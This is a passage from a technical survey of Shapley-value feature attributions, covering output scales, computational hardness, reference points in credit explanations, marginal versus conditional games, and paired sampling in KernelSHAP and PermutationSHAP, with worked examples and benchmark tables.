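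| Output | Empty | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.301 | 0.532 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the log-odds scale, each feature's attribution is its own effect. On the probability scale, feature 1 adds 0.381 when feature 2 is absent but only 0.222 when it is present, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. The pair therefore has a dividend of −0.159, although the model has no interaction term. Dividing the total rise of 0.833 in the ratio 2:3 would give 0.333 and 0.500, which are not the Shapley attributions.

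The probability attributions also depend on the reference score. If it were −6, the log-odds attributions would still be 2 and 3, but the probability attributions would fall to 0.119 and 0.148.

In a baseline game for an additive model, the attributions rank the features in the same order on the log-odds and probability scales. When either of two features is added to a coalition that contains neither, the one with the larger effect gives the higher score, and therefore the higher probability. The difference between their attributions is a weighted average of these output differences over all such coalitions, so it has the same sign on both scales. Anyone who only needs the largest contributor to the model's score can therefore work in log-odds.

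A log link causes less trouble than a logistic link because it makes the prediction a product with one factor per feature, which a logistic link does not. The arrival-time integral gives exact attributions for such products. For example, if a model adds up one term per feature to predict the logarithm of a cost, and two features multiply a reference cost of 100 by 2 and 3, their attributions are 200 and 300, which add up to the rise from 100 to 600.

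### Additive models that are hard to explain

With many features, exact attributions become intractable when the model's output is a label instead of a score. Bassan and colleagues prove this in a wider study of when attributions for additive models can be computed in polynomial time. They assume independent features, so the marginal and conditional games coincide.

| Values each feature can take | Components | Regression | Classification |
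|---|---|---|---|
| A small fixed set | Any | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Many discrete values or a continuous range | Splines | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Many discrete values or a continuous range | Neural networks or boosted trees | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula. The hardest of these problems are called #P-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

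For regression, the additive formula needs only the average of each component function. A program can compute this average by going through all of a feature's possible values if there are few, or by integrating the polynomial pieces if the component is a spline. In both cases, the work grows linearly with the size of the model.

Classification applies a step function after the sum, so the game no longer splits into one game per component. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 if the weights of the features that equal 1 sum to at least a threshold. The average label is the fraction of all $2^p$ inputs that reach the threshold. By efficiency, the attributions add up to the label minus this average. A fast algorithm for the attributions would therefore also give a fast way to count the inputs that reach the threshold, which is a #P-complete problem. With weights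 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 4, three of the eight inputs get the label 1, so the attributions at $(1,1,1)$ add up to 5/8.

Attributing labels remains hard with a finite background. Even with a single reference point, the game is a weighted vote in which a coalition either reaches the threshold or falls short, and computing Shapley values for weighted votes is also #P-complete. The computation is easier if the weights are small whole numbers and each feature has few possible values, because a program can then count how many combinations produce each total without listing them. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the model's coefficients, although the attributions then belong to the rounded model. The theorem covers only labels and does not settle how hard it is to attribute probabilities.

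Exact attributions can be hard to compute even for regression when the additive components are neural networks. The binary digits of a single input number can encode many yes-or-no variables, and a network can evaluate a logical formula on them. Averaging the network's output over all possible inputs then amounts to counting the formula's solutions. An additive form therefore makes exact regression attributions tractable for neural networks when features have few possible values, but not when their ranges are large or continuous.

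The paper puts boosted-tree components in the same class, but this should not be a problem for ordinary explainable boosting machines, whose components are lookup tables. Each average is a short sum once the probability of each table entry is known. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing features into bins as another way to avoid intractability.

### Moving the reference point

In the running example, $f(x)=10+2x_1+x_2^2-3x_3+x_1x_2$, the input is $(3,2,1)$ and the reference point is $(1,0,0)$. Let the reference value of feature 1 vary and call it $z_1$. The pairwise formula gives

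$$\phi_1=3\,(3-z_1),\qquad \phi_2=7+z_1,\qquad \phi_3=-3.$$

At $z_1=1$ the attributions are 6, 8 and −3, as before. At $z_1=4$ they are −3, 11 and −3, and they add up to 5 because the reference output has risen from 12 to 18. Feature 1's attribution changes sign because its value, 3, lies between the two reference values. Feature 2's attribution rises from 8 to 11, although its own value and reference value stay the same, because its share of the product $x_1x_2$ depends on the average of feature 1's value and reference value. Without the product term, changing feature 1's reference value would change only feature 1's attribution.

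Averaging over reference points can hide this disagreement. If the background of a marginal game contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(4,0,0)$ equally often, feature 1 gets a small positive attribution of 1.5, which is the average of a large positive attribution and a moderate negative one.

In any baseline game, a feature whose value equals its reference value gets an attribution of zero. The choice of reference point therefore determines which features can get a nonzero attribution.

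### Reasons for declining a credit application

The choice of reference point and output scale matters when a lender has to justify a refusal. US rules require clear reasons but do not prescribe a method for finding them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes baseline attributions, with an applicant the lender would approve as the reference point. The attributions divide the difference in log-odds of default between the refused applicant and the reference applicant. The paper uses log-odds because lenders typically fit their models on that scale.

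The authors, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, discuss several reference points:

- Lenders commonly use values at or near the best in the data. The paper considers percentiles, such as the median, more reasonable.
- The nearest point at which the lender would approve the loan shows the applicant the smallest sufficient change. However, the boundary is only an estimate, and a reference point that differs between applicants is harder to explain to them.
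- The nearest such point that changes only some features suits applicants who can improve some parts of their record more easily than others.

The method works with any of these and does not select one.

The case study uses simulated data on 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features. The model is a neural network whose predicted risk can only rise with features such as missed payments. The lender declines applicants with a default probability above 0.25. The reference point is the 75th percentile of each feature and has a default probability of 0.016.

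The first declined applicant has a default probability of 0.294, and the log-odds are 3.241 higher than the reference applicant's. A short credit history accounts for 1.928 of this difference, and three credit inquiries in the past 12 months account for 1.010, the second-largest contribution. The three features for overdue debts contribute nothing because they are zero for both applicants. If the reference applicant had also made three inquiries, the inquiries would contribute nothing either.

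Several features in this study measure nearly the same thing, such as inquiries over 12 months and over 24 months. Changing only one of them can produce an input unlike any real customer, and the model may be unreliable on such an input. Nair and colleagues therefore also replace related features as a block. The second declined applicant in the table has a default probability of 0.858 and several overdue accounts.

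| Group | First applicant, separate features summed | First applicant, block | Second applicant, separate features summed | Second applicant, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.928 | 1.925 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Inquiries | 1.196 | 1.173 | 0 | 0 |
| Overdue debts | 0 | 0 | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.104 | 0.126 | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Credit utilisation | 0.013 | 0.018 | −0.025 | −0.018 |

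If these games had only pairwise interactions, the two columns for each applicant would agree. Credit age is a single feature, but its attribution for the second applicant rises from 1.565 to 1.785 when other features form blocks. The network must therefore contain interactions among three or more features, so the four-evaluation formula would not be exact for it.

A later paper on credit models, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), averages block attributions over several approved reference applicants. It makes the same point that adding up TreeSHAP's values for the single features in a block generally gives a different answer from the block's attribution. It also warns that attributions with the correct total do not show that the lender chose its reference applicants well. They also do not identify the exact reason within a block. For example, a high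 attribution for revolving credit could mean high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

The conditional game is an alternative to blocks for handling correlated features. It replaces absent features with values that are plausible given the known ones, but under it even the simplest model can lose the closed form for its Shapley values.

Take $f(x)=2x_1$, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and explain the input $(1,1)$. The model ignores feature 2, but knowing that feature 2 equals 1 raises the expected value of feature 1 from 0 to 0.8. The coalition values are therefore 0 for the empty coalition, 2 for $\{1\}$, 1.6 for $\{2\}$ and 2 for both features. Hence

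$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-1.6)=1.2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.6-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0.8.$$

The marginal attributions are 2 and 0.

The same steps work for any linear model $f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$. Given $x_1$, the expected value of feature 2 is $\rho x_1$, and the reverse also holds. The single-feature values are therefore

$$v(\{1\})=(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)\,x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=(\beta_2+\rho\beta_1)\,x_2 .$$

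Feature 1's attribution is the average of $v(\{1\})$ and $f(x)-v(\{2\})$, which simplifies to

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

Each attribution equals the marginal attribution plus or minus the same transfer, which is zero when the features are uncorrelated. In the example, the transfer moves 0.8 from feature 1 to feature 2.

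*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar result for linear models with more than two normally distributed features. Each attribution is a linear function of the input's deviations from the feature means. Finding the coefficients exactly requires a calculation over all coalitions, but they do not depend on the input, so a program can compute them once and reuse them to explain every prediction quickly.

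Conditional attributions also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. If feature 1 is the only feature in the explanation of $2x_1$, its attribution is 2, and adding the unused feature 2 cuts it to 1.2. Chen and colleagues show this effect in health data from 25,535 Americans, using a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received credit when they included it in the explanation, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest using this to detect bias, because a model may depend on a sensitive feature indirectly through its correlates, but add that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

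### The recovery theorem

The general result behind these examples covers models of any interaction order. Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to $n$ features instead of only to single features. With $n=1$ they are the ordinary attributions. Suppose a model has order $n$, and either of these conditions holds:

- the game is marginal, whatever the dependence between features;
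- the game is conditional and the features are independent.

Then the $n$-Shapley value of each group equals the group's dividend, and the dividends, as functions of the input, decompose the model into terms of order at most $n$. These terms are one valid decomposition, which may differ from the one the modeller wrote down. The theorem also holds for the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap interaction indices.

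The marginal part holds because a marginal game's order never exceeds the model's, so groups larger than the model's order have zero dividends and cannot distort the values of smaller groups.

Under dependence, the conditional game fails at exactly this step. For $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ with standard normal features, Bordt and von Luxburg find the dividends

$$\theta_1=(1+\rho)x_1,\qquad \theta_2=(1+\rho)x_2,\qquad \theta_{12}=-\rho\,(x_1+x_2).$$

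Each single-feature dividend counts part of the other feature's effect, and the pair dividend corrects the double counting, so the game has order 2 even though the model has order 1. Shapley's rule splits the pair dividend between the two features, which makes feature 1's attribution depend on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. This problem doesn't arise when the features are independent, because the conditional game is then the same as the marginal game.

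### True to the model or true to the data

The failure to recover additive models does not settle which game is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal game in general. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers fed into the model. To explain the model, we ask how its output would change if we set some of these numbers by hand. Setting one input does not change the others, so the absent inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. We don't need to know how the real features influence one another for this argument, because the inputs cause the output by construction.

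Janzing and colleagues illustrate the conditional game with $f(x)=x_1$ and two binary features that are always equal. At $(1,1)$ each feature gets an attribution of 1/4, although the model never uses feature 2. Shapley's dummy axiom still holds, because it guarantees a zero only for features that never change a coalition's value, and feature 2 does change some of these values. Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper defined the game with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right quantity and that trying to estimate the conditional version better is a mistake.

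Unrealistic feature combinations cannot affect the attributions of an additive model, because the formula $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$ uses each component only at values that occur in the data. This greatly weakens the main objection to the marginal game, which is that it evaluates the model at impossible inputs, such as a tall person with the weight of a toddler. Such combinations can affect the result if the model has a pair term, because the formula then uses that term at combinations of an actual value and a background value.

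A better argument for the conditional game is that it gives the same attributions to models that make the same predictions on every input that can occur. Suppose two features with mean zero are always equal. The models $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_2$ then always make the same prediction. At $(1,1)$ their marginal attributions are $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, but their conditional attributions are all $(1,1)$. Someone who wants to learn about the world, and who sees the choice among these models as an accident of fitting, has reason to prefer the conditional attributions.

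Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression for default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their means. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This test favours the marginal game by design, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model removes exactly its marginal attribution. The test is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know how the bank's formula would respond to different inputs.

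The second experiment used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions found more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by marginal attributions. However, an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, achieved similar results with marginal attributions. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, so in this case changing the model was a much faster way to reflect the correlations than changing the game.

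A third approach is to intervene on the real features instead of the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does this, so its attributions depend on the causal structure. They equal the marginal attributions if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other in both directions. For $2x_1$ with correlation 0.8, the unused feature 2 gets 0.8 at $(1,1)$ if it causes feature 1, and 0 if feature 1 causes it. This approach can be used to answer questions about real changes, but it requires causal knowledge that neither the model nor the data supplies.

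*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) still described the choice of game as controversial. The marginal game is the better choice for the narrower task of describing how a fitted formula uses its inputs. It assigns zero to unused features and keeps the closed forms for additive and low-order models, whatever the dependence among features. Conditional attributions mix the model's behaviour with that dependence, so anyone who reports them should say so.

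### InstaSHAP

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, train an additive model with interaction terms to produce conditional attributions. They think the conditional game is the one that matters and object that the marginal game gives too much weight to a model's algebra. In their view, Janzing and colleagues' causal argument covers only what changes the model's output, not what causes the outcome in the world.

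Ordinary training fits the sum of all terms to the full prediction. InstaSHAP instead draws a random coalition $S$ for each training input and uses only the terms whose features all belong to $S$. It then fits their sum to the coalition's conditional value. With centred outputs and terms $g_T$ of at most $k$ features, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}g_T(x_T)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

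If the error reaches zero, each coalition's value equals the sum of the terms for its subsets. Only the conditional game's dividends have this property, so the terms must be those dividends. Splitting each term equally among its features then gives all the attributions in a single pass through the trained model.

The method is exact only if $k$ is at least the order of the conditional game, which can be higher than the order of the model. For $x_1+x_2$ with correlated features, $k=1$ is too small because it leaves no term for the pair dividend $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$. The conditional values are also estimated by another model, trained on inputs with some features hidden. InstaSHAP is therefore a fast approximation in practice. On synthetic data with ten features, its attributions were closer to the true ones than those of FastSHAP, which trains an unrestricted network to predict attributions directly.

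To test whether to trust Shapley attributions on a dataset, Enouen and Liu also propose training an additive model and checking whether it matches the black box. They tried this on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Black-box network | Additive model | With interaction terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals, normalised error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species from terrain, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
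| 200 bird species from photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The additive model does not match the networks on any of the three tasks, so the networks must rely on interactions that single-feature attributions cannot show. Allowing a few features to interact is enough to match them on the two tabular tasks but not on the photographs, where the last column uses groups of up to nine image patches.

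The test is informative when the additive model fails to match the black box's accuracy, but a match proves less than Enouen and Liu suggest, because the two models can still make different predictions. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers contained many high-order interactions although they tended to be less accurate than additive models. Such a classifier passes the accuracy test even though its attributions compress complicated joint effects. Fitting the additive model to the black box's predictions, an alternative that Enouen and Liu mention, is a stricter check. Even a perfect fit is not enough for the conditional game, because $x_1+x_2$ is additive but its conditional attributions mix the two features when they are correlated. Enouen and Liu prove that, in that case, only some additive functions have a conditional game without interactions.

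### Functional ANOVA for dependent features

Generalised functional ANOVA accounts for dependence between features without giving credit to features the model does not use. It keeps functional ANOVA's orthogonality constraint, which only requires a main effect to average to zero. The centred components of an additive model already average to zero, and the decomposition is unique, so these components are its terms. Treating the terms as dividends gives $\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$, the same attribution as in the marginal game.

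Higher-order models also keep their order. Decomposing a term that uses only the features in $B$ requires only the joint distribution of those features and produces no terms that involve features outside $B$. The resulting game therefore meets Hu and Wang's two conditions, and the pairwise and higher-order formulas apply to it.

The three games can still disagree about interactions. The table gives the attributions of features 1 and 2 for standard normal features.

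| Game | $2x_1$ at (1, 1), correlation 0.8 | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 0), correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | 2 and 0 | 0.55 and −1.05 |
| Conditional | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.75 and −1.25 |

Until recently, the difficulty was finding the terms. The definition describes them as the solution of an optimisation problem with constraints on every subset of features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give explicit building blocks for continuous features scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a set $S$, each building block is, up to a constant,

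$$\xi_S(x)=\frac{\prod_{j\in S}P_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)},\qquad m_j\ge1,$$

where $P_m$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $m$ and $p_S$ is the joint density of the features in $S$.

Dividing by the density makes each block $\xi_S$ orthogonal to functions of any proper subset of the features in $S$. When the product of $\xi_S$ and such a function is averaged over the data, the density in the average cancels the density in the denominator, leaving an ordinary integral. At least one feature in $S$ appears only in its Legendre polynomial, which integrates to zero from −1 to 1. Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one representation in these blocks. Finding the decomposition is therefore a regression problem whose regressors are known except for the densities, which must be estimated from the data.

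The proof assumes that the joint density is bounded and stays above some positive number everywhere in the box. This excludes normal distributions, although the decomposition exists for the normal example in the table. It also excludes features that determine one another, such as a number and its logarithm, and data with impossible combinations of values, which are the cases where dependence causes the most trouble.

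As a proof of concept, Ferrere and colleagues estimated the terms for neural networks, boosted trees and additive models on six datasets, using at most pairwise terms. The estimates explained between 85% and 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. The unexplained variance can come from estimation error as well as omitted higher-order interactions. A neural additive model of California house prices has no interactions, yet the single-feature terms explained only 94% of the variance in its predictions, so the other 6% must come from the estimation, for example from the limited degree of the polynomials or errors in the densities. Attributions computed from data are therefore approximate, even though the terms are exact in principle, and the paper provides no theory of the errors.

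## Sampling estimators that are exact when interactions stop at pairs

Most people estimate Shapley attributions with a general-purpose program that evaluates a sample of coalitions, rather than computing them with these formulas. The estimates usually contain sampling error, but if the game has no interactions beyond pairs, evaluating every sampled coalition together with its complement can remove that error entirely. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, the Python package SHAP samples in complementary pairs by default.

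### Two sampling estimators

PermutationSHAP applies the definition of the Shapley value to a random sample of feature orders. It adds the features one at a time in each order and averages each feature's contributions across orders. One order requires $p+1$ coalition values and gives an estimate for every feature. In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the estimates 4, 10 and −3, while the correct attributions are 6, 8 and −3.

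KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, is a regression in which each coalition is one observation. The outcome is the coalition's value, and the regressors show which features are present. The attributions are the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}w(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)},$$

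subject to adding up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. With all coalitions included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even if an additive function fits the game badly. The sampling version draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$ and runs an unweighted regression on the sample.

With three features, all six weights are equal. The table compares the coalition values of the running example, measured relative to the reference output of 12, with the values that the correct attributions predict.

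| Coalition | Actual | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| {2} | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| {3} | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Each coalition has the same error as its complement. This is true of every pairwise game, and it is the reason that pairing works.

### One feature order and its reverse

In PermutationSHAP, pairing means evaluating each feature order together with its reverse. The SHAP package's manual stated that this is exact for games of order 2, but Mayer and Wüthrich found no proof in the literature and supplied one. They show that any single order and its reverse are enough.

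Every other feature comes before feature $i$ in exactly one of the two orders, so the sets of features before $i$ in an order and in its reverse are complementary. Averaging $i$'s two contributions therefore gives the four-evaluation formula. In the running example, the reverse order 3, 2, 1 gives contributions of 8, 6 and −3 for features 1, 2 and 3. Averaging these with the contributions from the original order, 4, 10 and −3, gives 6, 8 and −3.

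The two orders share the empty and full coalitions, so together they require $2p$ coalition values. The proof uses only the game's dividends, so it also covers conditional games, provided the game itself has order 2.

With a three-way interaction, the result depends on the order. Adding $x_1x_2x_3$ to the running example gives these estimates:

| Order and its reverse | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
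|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 11 | −2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 22/3 | 31/3 | −2/3 |

The average over all three pairs is exact, but no single pair is. Pairing still makes the estimate for feature 1 much less variable, with a standard deviation of 0.94 for a random pair, compared with 2.54 for the average of two independent orders.

### Complementary pairs in KernelSHAP

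KernelSHAP needs at least two sampled coalitions for three features, because the fixed total supplies the third equation. In the running example, sampling $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ without pairing gives incorrect attributions for all three features, with 4 for feature 1, 6 for feature 2 and the remaining 1 for feature 3.

With pairing, the complement gives a second estimate of the combined attribution of the features in $S$: the prediction minus the value of the coalition without them. The regression in effect uses the average of the two estimates,

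$$\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\approx\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr].$$

For $\{1\}$ this average is $(4+8)/2=6$, and for $\{2\}$ it is $(6+10)/2=8$. Feature 3 gets $11-14=-3$, so all three attributions are now correct.

This average is exact for every pairwise game, which follows from Kar and colleagues' formula for the combined attribution of a group. Mayer and Wüthrich prove the same result from the matrix form $z^\top Az$, whose quadratic terms cancel between a coalition and its complement. Every equation in the regression therefore holds exactly at the true attributions. The regression recovers them once the sample has full rank, meaning that the equations and the fixed total have only one solution.

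This takes at least $p-1$ pairs, so the minimum is again $2p$ coalition values. The $p-1$ coalitions chosen, one from each pair, must be linearly independent of each other and of the full coalition. Mayer and Wüthrich state only the first condition, which is not sufficient. With three features, $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are linearly independent, but they are complements of each other, so they leave the split between features 2 and 3 undetermined.

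*Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, first posted in 2022, had already reported a case of this result in the SHAP package. The package starts with the coalitions that contain one feature or all but one, then moves towards the middle sizes. For six features, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara worked out where the regression puts the effect of a pair when it has no term for that pair. This is known as aliasing in the design of experiments. The first 12 coalitions and the full set of 62 both assign half of the effect to each member of the pair and none to the other features. In general, the first $2p$ coalitions are enough for a pairwise game.

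### Additive recovery

The two paired estimators behave differently when only part of the game is free of interactions beyond pairs. Suppose the features fall into two groups with no interactions between them, and the first group has no interactions beyond pairs. A single order paired with its reverse then gives exact attributions for the whole first group, whatever the interactions within the second. This is because the contribution of a feature in the first group depends only on which members of its own group come before it, and reversing the full order also reverses the order within the group.

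KernelSHAP lacks this property because it estimates all attributions in one regression. Take the running example with its three-way term, and add a fourth feature that contributes 5 to every coalition. If KernelSHAP samples $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ with their complements, it assigns 8, 11 and 0 to the first three features, which add up to 19 instead of the correct 17. The fourth feature gets the remaining 3 of the total of 22, instead of 5.

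Sampling all eight coalitions with one or three features improves the fourth feature's attribution to 4.5, but the correct value is 5. In general, if the sample consists of the $2p$ coalitions with one or $p-1$ features, a three-way dividend $\theta$ gives each of its members $\theta(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2p})$ instead of $\theta/3$, and every other feature gets $-\theta/(2p)$ instead of 0. With four features and $\theta=4$, the error for the fourth feature is −0.5. PermutationSHAP gives the fourth feature exactly 5 from any feature order, even without the reverse order.

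Mayer and Wüthrich demonstrate the difference on a game with five features. A coalition's value is a pairwise function of features 1 and 2 plus the exponential of a pairwise function of features 3, 4 and 5.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| One paired order | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

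One paired order gives exact attributions for features 1 and 2, but paired KernelSHAP with 100 random samples gave feature 1 an inexact attribution of −0.8593. Too small a sample is unlikely to explain the error, because only 15 different complementary pairs exist for five features. A random sample contains some pairs too often and others too rarely, which distorts the regression weights and shifts part of the misfit from the second group to the first.

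The individual estimates for features 3, 4 and 5 are far off, but their sum is 0.2719 in both rows. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order always gives the correct total for every group of features that does not interact with the rest. The contributions within such a group telescope to the group's full value, so a user who needs only these totals can stop after one order.

Mayer and Wüthrich consider additive recovery a clear reason to prefer PermutationSHAP. This reason applies to models with separate parts, but for other models the number of evaluations may matter more. In a ten-feature example with interactions of every order, PermutationSHAP had the smaller error per sample, but each sample took $2p$ evaluations, compared with two for a KernelSHAP pair. After adjusting for the number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

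The paper also proves that both estimators' errors are approximately normal in large samples and shrink with the square root of the sample size. A program can therefore estimate standard errors from the same sample it uses for the attributions.

### Why pairing also helps in other games

In their paper on the odd estimator, Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing helps in general. They split a game into odd and even parts, and only the odd part affects the attributions.

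Suppose a regression fits some function to the coalition values. Its error at a coalition $S$ has an even part $a$ and an odd part $b$, so the error is $a+b$ at $S$ and $a-b$ at the complement. Both coalitions have the same regression weight, and their squared errors add up to

$$(a+b)^2+(a-b)^2=2a^2+2b^2 .$$

The cross term $2ab$ has disappeared, so minimising the total amounts to separate regressions for the odd and even parts. A bad fit to the even part therefore cannot affect the attributions. Without pairing, the cross term remains, and the regression may distort the odd part to compensate for errors in the even part. This happened in the running example, when the unpaired sample of $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ gave attributions of 4 and 6.

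For a pairwise game, the odd part is additive, so KernelSHAP fits it exactly. A game with three-way interactions generally has an odd part that no additive function can fit exactly. Pairing still removes the interference from the even part, but some sampling error remains.

### Interaction terms in the regression

An obvious way to improve KernelSHAP is to add interaction terms to the regression. In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) fit a surrogate game with interactions of at most $k$ features and use its exact Shapley values as estimates for the original game. They prove that these estimates are exact for $k$ up to 3 if the regression includes all coalitions. With $p$ features, the surrogate has $p(p+1)/2$ terms for $k=2$ and $p(p^2+5)/6$ for $k=3$, which is 210 and 1,350 terms for 20 features.

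PolySHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, simplifies the method and extends the proof to any set of interaction terms. It estimates a coefficient for each chosen group of features and then divides the coefficient equally among the group's members. The surrogate doesn't need to match the game. KernelSHAP projects the game onto the additive functions, and PolySHAP first projects it onto a larger set that contains them. The intermediate step doesn't change the result when all coalitions are available, but it can reduce the error when only a sample is.

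The PolySHAP paper proves that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same attributions as a second-order fit, which includes all the pair terms, to the same sample, as long as the sample is large enough to determine the second-order fit. Mayer and Wüthrich's result for KernelSHAP then follows for such samples, because the second-order fit reproduces a pairwise game exactly. The two methods also agree on games with higher-order interactions, but their shared estimate is then generally not exact.

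PolySHAP reports the same pattern between third- and fourth-order fits. It conjectures that, for every odd $k$, paired fits of order $k$ and $k+1$ give the same attributions, but proves this only for $k=1$.

The paper on the odd estimator proves the conjecture by writing games in the Fourier basis, which has one function for each set of features $T$:

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

For a set of features $T$, the function $\chi_T(S)$ is 1 if the coalition $S$ contains an even number of $T$'s features and −1 otherwise. If $T$ has an odd number of features, exactly one of $S$ and its complement contains an odd number of them, so $\chi_T$ is odd; otherwise it is even. The games of order at most $k$ are exactly the linear combinations of the functions with $|T|\le k$. Going from an odd $k$ to $k+1$ therefore adds only even functions, which cannot change the attributions under paired sampling.

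Hu and Wang's formulas show the same pattern, since their weights for order 3 also work for order 4. A paired third-order regression is also exact for a game of order 4 if the sample determines all the odd terms. With 20 features, the regression needs at least 2,320 coalition values, compared with 422 for Hu and Wang's formula. It needs more because it estimates the three-way terms separately, while the formula doesn't estimate them.

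### What pairing and third-order terms achieve in practice

The PolySHAP benchmark covers 15 games with 8 to 101 features, and 30 predictions for each game. The tabular models are random forests, for which the benchmark uses the path-dependent game so that TreeSHAP can compute the exact Shapley values. For the image and language models, it uses baseline games and enumerates all coalitions. The budgets range from $p+1$ to 20,000 coalition values.

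The table shows mean squared errors for five of the games, with the same budget for every method within a row. Output scales differ between games, so errors are comparable only within rows.

| Game | Features | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, paired | Second order, unpaired | Third order, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | $4.2\times10^{-5}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $4.0\times10^{-8}$ |
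| Real estate values | 15 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Image classifier | 9 | $9.3\times10^{-5}$ | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | $3.4\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| Film review sentiment | 14 | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Health survey | 79 | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $2.6\times10^{-3}$ | $2.4\times10^{-1}$ | not feasible |

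Pairing reduced KernelSHAP's error by a factor of between 1.5 and 21 in all 14 games the paper tabulates. Adding third-order terms reduced it by a further factor of about 140 for the California house prices and 1,900 for the real estate values. These terms helped much less with the two neural networks, one for image classification and one for film reviews. A game with 79 features has over 82,000 terms up to order 3, far more than the budget allowed.

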